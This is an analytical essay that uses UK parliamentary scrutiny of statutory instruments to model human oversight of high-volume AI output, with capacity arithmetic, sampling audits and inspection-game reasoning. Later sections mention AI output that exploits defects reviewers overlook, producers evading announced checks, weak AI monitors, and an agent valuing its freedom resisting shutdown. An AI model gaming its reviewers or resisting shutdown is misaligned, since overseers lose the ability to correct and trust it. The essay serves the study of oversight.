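# Human oversight of high-volume AI output: evidence from parliamentary scrutiny of delegated legislation

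## How the UK Parliament checks delegated legislation

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check what the system produces or does, and can correct or stop it. It is easy to see how this works when there is little to check, but much less clear when AI systems can write code, answer letters and recommend decisions on individual cases far faster than the people responsible can read. Reviewers might read everything less carefully, or they might get better at picking out what matters. It is hard to learn which happens by studying AI alone, because much of this checking takes place inside companies and agencies, out of public view.

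Legislatures have had a version of this problem for decades. UK ministers make over a thousand legal instruments in an ordinary year under powers given by Parliament, and a few committees with small staffs check them. The committees publish lists of the instruments they examined, along with their objections and the departments' replies. When a department later fixes a mistake of any substance, it usually publishes a correcting instrument. An outsider can therefore often trace a defect (a fault that a competent reviewer with enough time would have objected to) back to the review that caught or missed it.

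### What an instrument is, and who writes it

Delegated legislation is law that ministers, or sometimes other bodies, make under a power in an Act of Parliament, known as the "parent Act". It usually takes the form of a statutory instrument, a document containing regulations, orders or rules. At the end of 2025, ministers made regulations on subjects as varied as motor fuel prices, compensation for people given infected blood, and flying near London's New Year celebrations.

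*Delegated Legislation*, a guide by the Hansard Society, which researches Parliament, gives the standard reason for the practice: Parliament lacks both the time and the capacity to legislate at the scale, speed and level of technical detail that modern government needs. It therefore sets the framework in an Act and leaves ministers to fill in the details. Elizabeth Gardiner, who headed the office that drafts government bills, gave peers a more practical explanation in a 2021 hearing of the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, *Departmental support of secondary legislation*. She said that a department that gets a bill on the fire brigade one year is unlikely to get another the next, so if the details still need consultation, it takes a power in the bill and works out the policy later. The same shortage of parliamentary time also limits how closely members can examine the resulting instruments.

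Policy officials decide what an instrument should do, and government lawyers draft it. Some of those lawyers work in the SI Hub, a central team that the Government Legal Department set up in 2015 to draft for all departments. It has about 25 drafters. If the instrument is to go through a parliamentary procedure, officials must also write an explanatory memorandum, a plain-English account of what the instrument does and why. The government's *Guide to Preparing Explanatory Memoranda (EMs) to Statutory Instruments* (2025) requires a senior civil servant and a minister to sign it off. Reviewers rely heavily on the memorandum, although it comes from the people whose work they are reviewing. Common faults in memoranda, according to the guide, include too little information, undefined jargon and claims without evidence.

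### The negative procedure

Most instruments that Parliament can reject follow the negative procedure, under which they become or stay law unless a House votes against them in time. Suppose a department wants to change the rules on who qualifies for council housing. *Statutory Instrument Practice* (2017), the National Archives' guide for officials, describes the steps the text then goes through.

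An instrument is "made", and becomes law, when the minister or an authorised official signs it, though the text normally names a later date for it to come into force. The department submits it for registration, and staff at the National Archives check its form and give it a number. The department then lays it before Parliament by delivering copies to the proper officers of each House, and the text goes online. The parliamentary committees see the final version only at this stage. By convention, at least 21 days should pass between laying and entry into force.

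Laying an instrument also gives either House 40 days to pass a motion to annul it, which MPs call a "prayer". The 40 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued (between sessions), or when both Houses are adjourned for more than four days. In the Commons, however, the government controls most of the timetable and need not find time for a debate. According to the UK Parliament's short guide *Negative procedure*, a backbencher's prayer is unlikely to be debated unless a large number of other members sign it. The Commons last annulled an instrument in 1979. If nobody forces a vote within the 40 days, the instrument stays law.

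If a prayer succeeds, nobody may take further steps under the instrument after the vote, and the monarch may then formally revoke it. Anything officials did under it before the vote remains valid, and the department is free to make a new instrument.

So review under this procedure normally comes after release, and sometimes after use has begun. *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, gives an example from barristers at Garden Court Chambers. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments found a drafting error in 2016 regulations on eligibility for housing and homelessness help two weeks after they had come into force.

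### The affirmative procedure, and its urgent variant

The parent Act usually requires the affirmative procedure for powers that Parliament regards as more important or sensitive. Under this procedure, an instrument needs Parliament's approval to come into force or to stay in force. In the usual form, the minister lays a draft and cannot sign it until the Commons and, in most cases, the Lords have approved it. The UK Parliament's *Draft affirmative* lists the Infected Blood Compensation Scheme (Amendment) Regulations 2026 among its recent examples.

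Before a draft of this kind reaches either House, the department routinely sends it to the Joint Committee's legal counsel for an extra check, while the text is still easy to change. Once the department has laid the draft, the Lords may not vote on approval until the Joint Committee has reported on it, and by convention they also wait for their own policy committee to report. The Commons has not committed itself to waiting for committee reports in the same way. Fox and Blackwell (2014) recommended that it should in *The Devil is in the Detail*, a book-length study of the system.

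In the Commons, the debate nearly always takes place in a Delegated Legislation Committee, a temporary group of MPs that meets to discuss one instrument or a small batch. The debate can last up to 90 minutes, and the full House votes on a later day without further debate. In the Lords, members debate the draft in the chamber or in Grand Committee, which sits in a separate room and is open to any peer. The chamber takes the final decision in both cases. If both Houses approve the draft, the minister signs it. The process normally takes four to six weeks, and the department can withdraw the draft, change it and lay a new one at any point before the minister signs.

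Under the "made affirmative" variant, the minister signs the instrument before Parliament votes. It can take effect at once, but lapses unless Parliament approves it within a fixed period, usually 28 or 40 days. The Institute for Government notes in *Secondary legislation* that ministers used this route for the coronavirus lockdown rules in England and Wales. Under this procedure, members decide whether to keep rules that people have already been living under for weeks, rather than whether to let them start.

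Parliament fixes the procedure when it passes the parent Act, before anyone has written the instrument. This is a form of triage, a way of deciding which items get full review, light review or none. But Parliament is sorting powers, and an instrument may turn out to be more or less important than the power suggested. The Constitution Committee was particularly uneasy about Acts that require approval only for the first use of a power, because a minister could use the power again to make far-reaching changes under only the negative procedure. Under a few Acts, including the one that prepared for Brexit, committees can examine a proposed negative instrument and recommend the affirmative procedure instead.

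Many instruments are subject to no parliamentary control, according to *Parliamentary control and scrutiny* in Erskine May, the standard manual of parliamentary practice. These include most orders that bring sections of an Act into force, and many local instruments.

### Who reads what

The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, with seven members from each House in 2026, examines legal and drafting questions but does not consider the merits of a policy. It usually meets every week that Parliament sits. It covers nearly all instruments of general application, including those that departments need not lay before Parliament. It does not cover local instruments that Parliament has no say over, such as the hundreds of short-lived orders that close a piece of airspace.

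*Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, lists the grounds on which the committee can report an instrument. Two matter most for legality and quality. The first is doubt about whether the minister had the power to make the instrument, or an unusual use of that power. The second is drafting that appears defective. The committee can also report an instrument because its meaning needs explaining, it has retrospective effect without clear authority, it imposes a charge, or the parent Act shields it from challenge in the courts. It can report unjustified delay in publishing or laying an instrument, and delay in notifying Parliament when an instrument has come into force before being laid. The last ground covers anything else that does not touch the instrument's merits, and the committee uses it to criticise poor legislative practice.

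The committee "reports" an instrument by drawing it to the special attention of both Houses. It first puts questions to the department, and it publishes the answers. A reported instrument is not necessarily faulty, since a request for explanation may only clear up a detail. Some errors also do not lead to a report. When counsel find a small and obvious error, they write to the department, which may be able to fix it with a correction slip.

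The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines the policy of instruments that come before the Lords. It can draw an instrument to the House's attention if, for instance, it seems likely to achieve its aim imperfectly or its explanatory material is inadequate. The Commons has no equivalent committee. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Sixth Report* (2026) lists five staff: a clerk, three advisers and an operations officer. The advisers question departments directly, and according to the government's guide for officials, committees often need a reply the same day because the time for scrutiny is so short.

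Delegated Legislation Committees each have 16 to 18 MPs, whom the party whips in effect choose and who usually have no expertise in the subject. They debate the instrument and then agree a motion that they have "considered" it. *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (Matthew England, 2024) counts 154 instruments whose approval MPs debated in these committees between November 2023 and early May 2024, and 6 debated in the Commons chamber. Most debates finish well inside the 90 minutes. They should not be counted as a second technical review, because the close reading has either already happened in the other two committees or is still going on elsewhere.

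### What a reviewer can do about a bad instrument

None of these committees can stop an instrument. A critical report warns members and embarrasses the department, but the instrument goes ahead unless the minister withdraws or replaces it or a House votes it down. With a few exceptions, such as orders under the Census Act 1920, the Houses cannot amend an instrument. They must accept or reject all of it, and a member who objects to one paragraph out of fifty will rarely want to reject the other forty-nine. Between 1950 and the Hansard Society's 2014 study, Parliament rejected 16 of more than 169,000 instruments, about one in ten thousand.

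Members disagree about whether the lack of a power to amend instruments matters. Lord Hope of Craighead, a senior crossbench peer, told the Constitution Committee that without one, many debates were "really just empty shadowboxing". The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee answered that a general power to amend could defeat the purpose of delegating, which is to save parliamentary time for larger matters. It preferred ministers to keep instruments short and confined to subsidiary detail. The Constitution Committee did not propose a power to amend, but it concluded that without a genuine risk of defeat, Parliament was doing little more than rubber-stamping.

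The count of rejections understates the effect of review because it omits cases where a department changes a draft after a letter from counsel or replaces a faulty instrument after a critical report. A court can also hold an instrument invalid if it goes beyond the minister's power, but only if somebody brings a case. All of these remedies depend on someone noticing the fault, and changing a draft or replacing an instrument also depends on the department's willingness to act.

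### How much there is to read

From the early 1990s to 2015, departments produced about 3,000 to 3,500 instruments a year, of which around 1,200 were subject to parliamentary scrutiny. The instruments also got longer, and their annual total rose from 6,550 pages in 1990 to 11,888 in 2009, the last year in that series.

The number then fell to a little over 1,200 in both 2016 and 2017. Part of the drop may reflect a change in what was counted, because the Constitution Committee's chart for the earlier years includes Scottish instruments as well as UK ones, and its later figures do not. The official count for 2025 is 1,111 UK instruments. The pace in 2026 looks much the same. By 27 October, the numbering had reached 1,121 in *Daily List 209* (2026) from TSO, the official publisher, though UK and Welsh instruments share that numbering.

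Very few people read the thousand or so documents laid before Parliament each year. In the six months that England counted, departments laid about 18 instruments a week, of which 16 or so went to the Lords. Divided among three advisers, those 16 come to between five and six each per week, and every instrument has its own background law and policy. The Joint Committee examined 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 session and published at least 53 reports, so an average meeting dealt with up to 25 instruments. It reported about a tenth of the total. Peaks in the workload exceed these averages and put the most strain on a fixed number of staff.

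### The counterparts in AI oversight

The table matches the parts of this system, by function, with their rough equivalents in human checking of an AI system's work. It leaves open how far the comparison holds. One clear difference is that a minister answers to Parliament for an instrument, while an AI system is not accountable to anyone, and responsibility falls on the people who run it.

| Part | In Parliament | In AI oversight |
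|---|---|---|
| Item | A statutory instrument | An output or action, such as a code change or a decision on a case |
| Producer | A department's officials and lawyers, acting for a minister | An AI system that a company or agency runs |
| Producer's explanation | The explanatory memorandum | The system's own summary of its work, or its stated reasons |
| Sift (a quick first look at every item) | Under some Acts, a committee's look at proposed negative instruments to see which need the affirmative procedure | A person or a second AI system that picks out outputs for closer review |
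| Reviewer | The two scrutiny committees and their staff | The person who approves or audits outputs |
| Power to stop | A vote of either House, or withdrawal by the minister | Refusing approval, undoing the action or switching the system off |
| Later discovery of a defect | A correcting instrument or a court ruling | An incident, a complaint or a repair |

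## What theory says happens when volume outgrows review

A committee with a fixed staff has a fixed number of hours, so every extra instrument takes time away from the others. A small model with invented numbers helps show what follows from this.

### A worked example

Suppose that reviewers have 600 hours a year to check 1,200 items, close to the number of instruments in an ordinary year, and that 10% of the items contain one defect each. A reviewer who spends t hours on a defective item finds the defect with probability 1 − e^(−2t), where e is about 2.718. This formula assumes that the chance of finding a defect not yet found stays the same from minute to minute. Half an hour gives a 63% chance of finding the defect, one hour 86% and two hours 98%, so the early minutes add the most to the chance of success.

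If the reviewers spread their time evenly, each item gets half an hour. They catch about 76 of the 120 defects and miss 44. If the volume doubles to 2,400 items and the reviewers still have 600 hours, each item gets 15 minutes and the catch rate falls from 63% to 39%. They then catch about 94 of 240 defects and miss 146.

The reviewers have found more defects than before because there were more to find. An annual report that listed only the defects found would suggest an improvement in a year when the number missed more than tripled. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the same problem in a more general model of overloaded institutions such as patent offices. In that model, review works only while the total time the items need stays within the reviewers' available time. Beyond that point, undetected errors rise with volume, but the institution sees and responds to only the errors it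 detects.

In the example, reviewers with 600 hours can also never expect to catch more than 120 defects, however many items arrive. At 12,000 items, they have three minutes for each and catch about 114 of the 1,200 defects.

More staff would help, but the hours needed depend on the target. After the doubling, restoring the catch rate to 63% takes 1,200 hours. Bringing the number of misses back to 44 takes about 2,030 hours, because reviewers must then catch 82% of the defects, and the last ones take the longest to find. Better producers may not solve the problem either. If the share of defective items halves to 5% while volume doubles, there are still 120 defects, but reviewers have less time for each item and miss 73 defects instead of 44. Naito uses this kind of arithmetic to argue against the view that nominal oversight is acceptable as long as AI makes fewer errors than people, because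 the absolute number of errors matters when a single failure can do great harm.

The exact curve is a guess, but some evidence supports its general direction. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) finds that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has kept up with submissions, with about four reviews per paper since 2021. Since 2022, however, the reviews have become shorter and the reviewers less confident. This looks like a case of even review under pressure, though shorter reviews need not mean worse decisions.

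### Reading everything thinly, or some things properly

In the example, if reviewers instead gave half an hour each to half of the 2,400 items and ignored the rest, they would catch only about 76 defects, compared with 94 with thin review of everything, because they would give up the valuable early minutes of review on 1,200 items.

A small change reverses the result. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to work out what an item is about before they can start to find defects. Reviewers then catch about 37 defects if they spend 15 minutes on each of 2,400 items, but about 58 if they spend half an hour on each of 1,200. Statutory instruments probably fit this assumption, since an amending regulation means little until the reader has found the text it amends. So the best policy depends on how long it takes to understand an item, which an overseer can measure.

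Gan models the share of output that gets checked at all. If machines can do a share m of the checking, then

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG),

with an upper limit of 1. V is the available human capacity, G is the number of items, and κ is the human effort that each one needs. Take m = 0.2 and enough people for half of the human work. The checked share is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of items doubles, it drops to 0.4. If machines can do all the checking, it stays at 1 whatever the volume. The formula deals only with coverage. It leaves out how many errors there are and whether the checkers notice them.

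An overloaded reviewer can also keep approving everything without really reading it. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that human review ends up this way when AI agents produce decisions much faster than people can verify them. Approval remains a formal requirement, but reviewers base it on proxy signals, such as passing automated tests in code review, instead of understanding. The paper derives this from the mismatch in speed, so it is a prediction about behaviour rather than a finding.

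### When a sift pays for itself

Triage is meant to direct scarce review hours to the items most likely to contain defects. With the original curve and 2,400 items, suppose that reviewers first spend three minutes on each item to judge how risky it looks. This sift takes 120 hours and, for simplicity, finds no defects. The remaining 480 hours go to the riskiest-looking third, 800 items, which get 36 minutes each. Reviewers now have a 70% chance of finding a defect in that third and no chance of finding one elsewhere.

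| Illustration | Defects | Caught | Missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 items, even review | 120 | 76 | 44 | 63% |
| 2,400 items, even review | 240 | 94 | 146 | 39% |
| 2,400 items, sift places 70% of defects in the top third | 240 | 117 | 123 | 49% |
| 2,400 items, sift places 50% of defects in the top third | 240 | 84 | 156 | 35% |

The sift must place about 56% of the defects in the top third to catch as many as reviewing without a sift. Chance would place 33% there. A sift can therefore be much better than guessing and still do worse than no sift, because sifting takes a fifth of the hours and leaves two-thirds of the items without further review. Even the better sift in the table does not bring the catch rate back to what it was before the doubling.

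The sift also takes longer as volume grows. At 12,000 items, spending three minutes on each would use all 600 hours and leave none for full review. Beyond some volume, people cannot take even a quick first look at everything and must rely on software, a rule fixed in advance, or a sample.

The table also counts every defect equally. An overseer may reasonably prefer a sift that finds fewer defects but catches those that could do the most damage. The choice between the negative and affirmative procedures has a similar purpose.

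### Estimating what review has missed

Reviewers cannot calculate any of these catch rates from their own findings alone, because they also need the total number of problems, which has to come from another source.

The overseer can estimate the defect rate among items that the sift passed by fully reviewing a random sample of them. If a sample of 300 contains no defects, the rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This is because, at a defect rate of 1%, the probability of finding no defects in 300 items is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at higher rates it is lower still.

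Audits are attractive when output grows quickly because the sample size they need hardly depends on volume. A sample of 300 supports the same conclusion about the defect rate whether 1,600 items passed or 1.6 million. But a low rate can still mean many defects, since 1% of 1.6 million is 16,000.

The auditors also have to be good at finding defects. On the curve above, a half-hour audit would miss 37% of the defects in the sample. A clean result would then support a limit of about 1.6% rather than 1%, and the audit would take 150 hours, a quarter of the annual budget. To catch 95% of the defects, the auditors would need an hour and a half per item, or 450 hours. For a small organisation, measuring the miss rate may use up a good part of the time available for ordinary review.

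The other estimate uses two checkers who examine the same items without seeing each other's notes. Suppose one finds 60 defects, the other finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The second checker found a third of the first checker's defects. If the second checker finds a third of all defects, there are about 120 in total. Together the two found 80, which leaves about 40 that neither saw. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next.

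The estimate assumes that the two checkers find defects independently. If both tend to notice the same easy defects, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. In the extreme case, adding 100 defects that neither checker can recognise would leave both lists, and therefore the estimate of 120, unchanged. The estimate is too high when the checkers look for different things. This is why the method can't be used to compare the two parliamentary committees' lists. The Joint Committee reads for legality and drafting and the Lords committee for policy, so the small overlap between their lists would make the estimated total far too large.

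### Waiting for complaints

Overseers can also rely on other people to find some of the problems. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two ways for the US Congress to monitor government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it helps citizens and interest groups monitor agencies, for instance by giving them access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court.

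The argument starts from the premise that members of Congress want re-election, as Magazinnik explains in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides. A patrol takes up their time on matters that no constituent may care about. An alarm brings them a problem that somebody does care about and that others have done the work of finding, and lets them take credit for dealing with it. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that legislators would prefer alarms, and that agencies could be highly accountable to a Congress that did little patrolling.

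In the UK system, the committees patrol, while court cases and letters from affected businesses serve as alarms. Alarms suit high volumes because the people affected by each item can examine it themselves, which saves reviewers' time. They fail when nobody has both the knowledge and a reason to complain. Someone whom an agency wrongly pays a benefit, for example, probably will not report it, and a security flaw in a program bothers nobody until an attacker uses it. Complaints also usually come after the harm. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes fire-alarm oversight as happening when something has gone really wrong in the executive branch. Somebody also has to read the complaints, and AI can produce those in bulk too.

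The political scientist Rachel Potter, whom Magazinnik quotes, objects that McCubbins and Schwartz treat agencies as more passive than they are. Agencies respond to the procedures legislators set up and can use them to their own advantage. Whoever writes an item often also decides how easily outsiders can see what is wrong with it.

### Review as a deterrent

So far we have assumed that review does not affect how many defects producers create. If producers take more care because someone might check, review can prevent defects even when reviewers read very little. Game theorists work out when this happens using inspection games, which grew out of arms control in the 1960s.

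Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, illustrates inspection games with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Buying a ticket and dodging the fare cost a passenger the same on average when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. If, for example, the fare is €3 and the fine is €60, that means checking one passenger in 20. The transport company collects nothing from checking honest passengers, so checks cover their cost only if the share of dodgers is at least the cost of a check divided by the fine. If a check costs €1, the system settles with one passenger in 60 travelling without a ticket. A higher fine reduces both the share of passengers checked and the share who dodge.

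A second model in the same paper deals with arms-control treaties. A state gains d if it cheats undetected and loses b if inspectors catch it. It will comply if the chance of detection is greater than d / (b + d). If the penalty is 19 times the gain, a chance just over 5% is enough. If the penalty equals the gain, the chance must be over 50%. With no penalty, only certain detection removes the temptation to cheat. A small chance of review therefore deters only if the penalty is much larger than the gain.

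Departments and software companies rarely plan their defects, but they do choose how much care to take, and the same reasoning applies to that choice. Suppose that one more hour of checking by the producer cuts the chance of a defect from 10% to 5%. If reviewers catch 63% of defects, the extra hour lowers the chance of a caught defect by about 3 percentage points. The hour is worthwhile to the producer only if the penalty for a caught defect is equivalent to more than about 32 hours of work. When volume doubles and the catch rate falls to 39%, that threshold rises to about 51 hours. Overload therefore reduces both the share of defects that reviewers find and the producers' incentive to avoid them.

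Parliament's committees have only modest penalties to offer: some embarrassment for the department and sometimes the work of writing a correcting instrument.

What producers know about the checks also matters. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses inspectors who announce a strategy and commit to it. In one of Avenhaus's later examples, where inspections can raise false alarms, legal behaviour is an equilibrium only once the inspector commits publicly to how strict the checks will be. Announcing which items will be checked, however, could help producers evade the checks. In Munich, the fares, fines and rate of checks roughly fitted the formula, but the inspectors earned only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspects this was partly because regular fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away in time.

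### Where AI output differs from instruments

The arithmetic above applies to anything that people check. Applying Parliament's experience to AI output depends on further assumptions, which hold fairly well for government departments but less well for AI systems.

The most obvious difference is how fast output can grow. Departments need officials and lawyers to write instruments, so production is slow for much the same reasons as review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that an AI system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed code changes) a week. The Joint Committee examined roughly that many instruments in the whole 2024–26 session. But many pull requests are tiny, and Stripe has far more engineers than the committee has lawyers. As the paper notes, the figure also does not measure how deeply people review the changes or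 how many defects get through.

Naito calculates that if a review system's load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years, and even a one-off 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth is more effective, as halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Naito therefore proposes capping what institutions accept for review and making large or repeated submissions wait longer.

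The preprint server arXiv introduced such a limit in 2026, allowing each person two submissions a month. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. But Naito's warning is meant for institutions that must accept work from anyone. A company that runs its own AI agents can reduce their output when its reviewers fall behind. In that respect it is better placed than a parliamentary committee, which has to take whatever ministers lay.

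Errors in AI output are also likely to be less varied than defects in instruments, which come from many teams. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they are likely to repeat a mistake wherever the same situation occurs. This can help the overseer, because once a reviewer recognises the pattern in one item, a search may turn up all the others, and a single fix to the model may prevent more. But if reviewers do not recognise a kind of mistake, they may pass every instance of it. Shared errors also make the two-checker estimate unreliable if both checkers are copies of one model. They will often agree, which will look like evidence that little remains to be found.

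People in government and business are known to adapt their work to the checks it faces. When the European Patent Office introduced extra fees for long lists of claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to work that Naito cites. Rewriting a document to fit a new rule used to take human effort, but language models now do it routinely. Training can produce a subtler form of adaptation without anyone intending it, because developers who reward a model for output that reviewers approve also reward any defects that reviewers tend to overlook. Selecting items at random helps against a producer that has learned which items get checked, but it does little about faults that the reviewer would miss anyway.

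Penalties are harder to transfer to AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) argues against assuming that fines and prison deter AI agents, which do not by default value money or freedom. An agent made to care about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one made to care about its freedom might resist shutdown. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which incentives do not fix. The inspection game still applies to the people around the system. A company that loses customers or pays damages when reviewers find defects has a reason to test its model more carefully, just as a department has a reason to check its drafts.

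Parliament's committees normally have about three weeks to review an instrument before it takes effect, though they sometimes report afterwards. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in an afternoon. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of a researcher whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. She loses the benefit of the secretary if she approves each action, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may notice a harm only after it has built up. They suggest that she set rules and limits beforehand, list the situations in which the agent must stop and ask, and revise the rules after inspecting what it did. This approach has the same weakness as a parent Act, because the person who writes the limits has to foresee what will matter.

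Machines can also review, which is the difference that most favours AI. Suppose that software checks all 2,400 items in the example and catches 60% of the 240 defects, and that people then review everything as before and catch 39% of the rest. Together they catch about 182 defects and miss 58, which nearly makes up for the doubling of volume. The calculation assumes that the software and the people miss different things, and that people review just as carefully when software has already checked the items.

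Under Gan's formula, checking can keep up with any volume if a mechanical test can settle whether an output is correct. In other cases the checker is another AI system that can be wrong, and Naito objects that someone must then verify the verifier. That objection is fair, but a random audit can measure how often the checker errs, and the size of the audit barely grows with volume. Kolt calls AI monitors promising but potentially perilous. They share the weaknesses of the systems they check, and a failure would do more damage once people rely on them.

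### Do lessons from government carry over?

The current argument about AI is similar to an older one among scholars of delegation. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that expected expert officials to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating power amounted to giving it away, and another that thought the existing oversight was enough.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues for learning from administrative law, the law that governs public agencies. Agencies know more than the legislatures and courts that oversee them, and their aims may drift from their public purpose. People who delegate decisions to AI face both problems. In response, US law limits what Congress may delegate and requires a clear guiding principle. It also requires agencies to give their true reasons, consider the whole record of evidence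 and hear from the public. A judge can tell whether an agency ignored half of the evidence without knowing whether the pollution limit it set is correct. Caputo writes about using AI to design rules for AI, calls the analysis preliminary, and accepts that administrative law fits many of the problems poorly.

Procedures that demand reasons make a decision easier to check, but they also give overloaded reviewers more to read. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a recent change to the US air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, during which the agency processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks that AI could break this pattern by letting courts and legislators query large records with little effort. Overseers could also evaluate an AI system once and rely on the result across many decisions, so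 that the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. That would work only as long as the evaluation still described the system in use, so Caputo proposes rules for when a model update requires a new process.

Baum and colleagues keep the basic scheme of delegation, in which a principal authorises certain actions, requires reports and sets constraints. But they doubt that a principal can rely on an AI agent to have the shared understanding that makes delegation between people work. A manager can ask a subordinate whether she sees why something matters, and a junior official picks up a department's unwritten standards over the years. Neither is reliable with an AI agent, so the principal has to spell out much more in advance.

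Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that lessons from overseeing human institutions no longer apply when the gap in ability between overseers and the system they oversee is large enough. Rost's example of oversight that works is a central bank, which publishes its reasoning, answers to legislators and has leaders whom politicians can replace. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still hold, but all of them rely on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves, with the help of staff economists. Overseers of a system far more capable than any human institution could not follow its reasons, test its answers or be sure that a sanction would work, so the checks would fail together. Rost is discussing a hypothetical superintelligence with constitutional powers, and grants that people can evaluate institutions whose advantage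 over them is moderate.

The capacity model helps to clarify this disagreement. In the original curve, a reviewer with unlimited time finds every defect. Caputo's remedies make better use of limited time or reduce the time needed to understand the material. Rost's concern corresponds to a curve that levels off below 100%. If reviewers can recognise only half of the defects however long they look, then in the original example they will never catch more than 60 of the 120, even with extra staff. Finding the other 60 would take outside evidence, such as an accident or a mechanical test, because an audit by people with the same limits would miss them too.

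A competent lawyer with enough time can usually tell whether a piece of delegated legislation is defective. Competent reviewers with enough time can also judge a good deal of AI output, including letters, routine code and decisions on benefit claims. Parliamentary records are a poor guide to overseeing AI output that no competent person could judge.

Gan raises the possibility that the boundary could also move because fewer people learn to review. People may learn to evaluate work by doing it, making mistakes and seeing what a correct result requires. If AI takes over the drafting, fewer juniors get that practice, and there would be fewer skilled reviewers years later, when those juniors should have become senior. This prediction remains untested. If it is right, the 600 hours in the example are not fixed, because some of them depend on people continuing to do work that a machine could do.

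## What the committees' records show in an ordinary session

The capacity model uses invented defect rates and catch rates. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments publishes a return on its own work, which is the closest Parliament comes to measuring either rate. It gives the number of instruments the committee objected to, the reasons, and the departments responsible. The return for the 2024–26 session is a useful baseline because departments were making instruments at about the usual rate.

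### What the Joint Committee objected to

The committee examined 1,324 instruments and reported 138 of them, about 10%. Its most frequent complaint, in 52 cases, was that a department had not followed proper legislative practice. The drafting appeared defective in 49 instruments, and in 21 the committee doubted whether the minister had the legal power to make the instrument as written. It reported 26 because their form or meaning needed explaining. The remaining complaints concerned four unusual uses of a power, three unjustified delays and one case of apparent retrospective effect.

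These counts add up to more than 138 because 15 instruments fell under more than one ground. Two of them, the Criminal Procedure Rules 2025 and a planning order for an entertainment resort at Bedford, fell under three.

Because requests for explanation are often harmless, the committee gives each department's total with and without them. Excluding those it reported solely for explanation, the committee reported 120 instruments, or 9% of those it examined.

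The rates differed widely between departments, as this selection from the return shows.

| Department or body | Instruments | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| Office for Students | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Ministry of Justice | 95 | 19 | 20% |
| Department for Transport | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government | 115 | 14 | 12% |
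| Home Office | 134 | 15 | 11% |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 69 | 3 | 4% |
| Treasury | 140 | 4 | 3% |
| Northern Ireland Office | 21 | 0 | 0% |

Some of this spread is chance. At the average rate, a body with 21 instruments would have none reported about one time in ten, so the Northern Ireland Office's clean record is weak evidence of good drafting. Chance is a less likely explanation for the Ministry of Defence's result. At the average rate, a body with 22 instruments would have eight or more reported about once in a thousand times, which is unlikely even for the worst of the 24 bodies in the return.

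The reports may have causes other than careless drafting. A body that makes many orders from one template could be reported several times for the same drafting habit. Departments also differ in how many of their instruments go through the affirmative procedure, which adds an extra check.

A table of this kind is one of the few penalties the committee can impose, although it says it does not publish these figures to "name and shame" departments. In the inspection game, publicity increases the penalty for a caught defect without requiring the committee to read anything more.

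### What the count leaves out

The 138 mostly exclude the small errors that the committee's counsel settle by letter. The number of correction slips gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. In Lords debates on a bill that would have put the correction-slip process on a statutory footing, the minister said that the previous session had needed "only 69 correction slips", all for minor typographical errors (Parallel Parliament, *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill*). The bill reached its last Lords stage in June 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Third Reading*, 2025).

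That session lasted less than seven months. At the same rate, there would have been over 200 slips in the 2024–26 session, well above the number of reported instruments. The comparison is loose because departments and the National Archives presumably spot some of these errors without the committee's help.

Only one of the 138 instruments the committee reported was an affirmative draft, an order on ministerial salaries that appeared to have retrospective effect. The committee links this low number to the check its counsel carry out before drafts are laid, when departments can still fix problems. It also examines the final version.

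The size of the effect depends on how many drafts there were. In the first six months of the 2023–24 session, England counted 136 affirmative drafts among 459 instruments laid, or 30%. Drafts must make up a smaller share of the Joint Committee's workload, because it also reads instruments that departments never lay. If they made up a fifth of it in 2024–26, the committee reported one of about 265 drafts, compared with 137 of about 1,060 other instruments, or 13%.

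Early correction may not explain the whole gap. Departments may take more care over drafts that ministers will have to defend in a debate. Counsel who overlook a fault on the first reading may also overlook it on the second, and the committee may hesitate to criticise a text that its own lawyers have already seen. Still, the gap between 13% and less than 1% is so large that the early check probably explains much of it.

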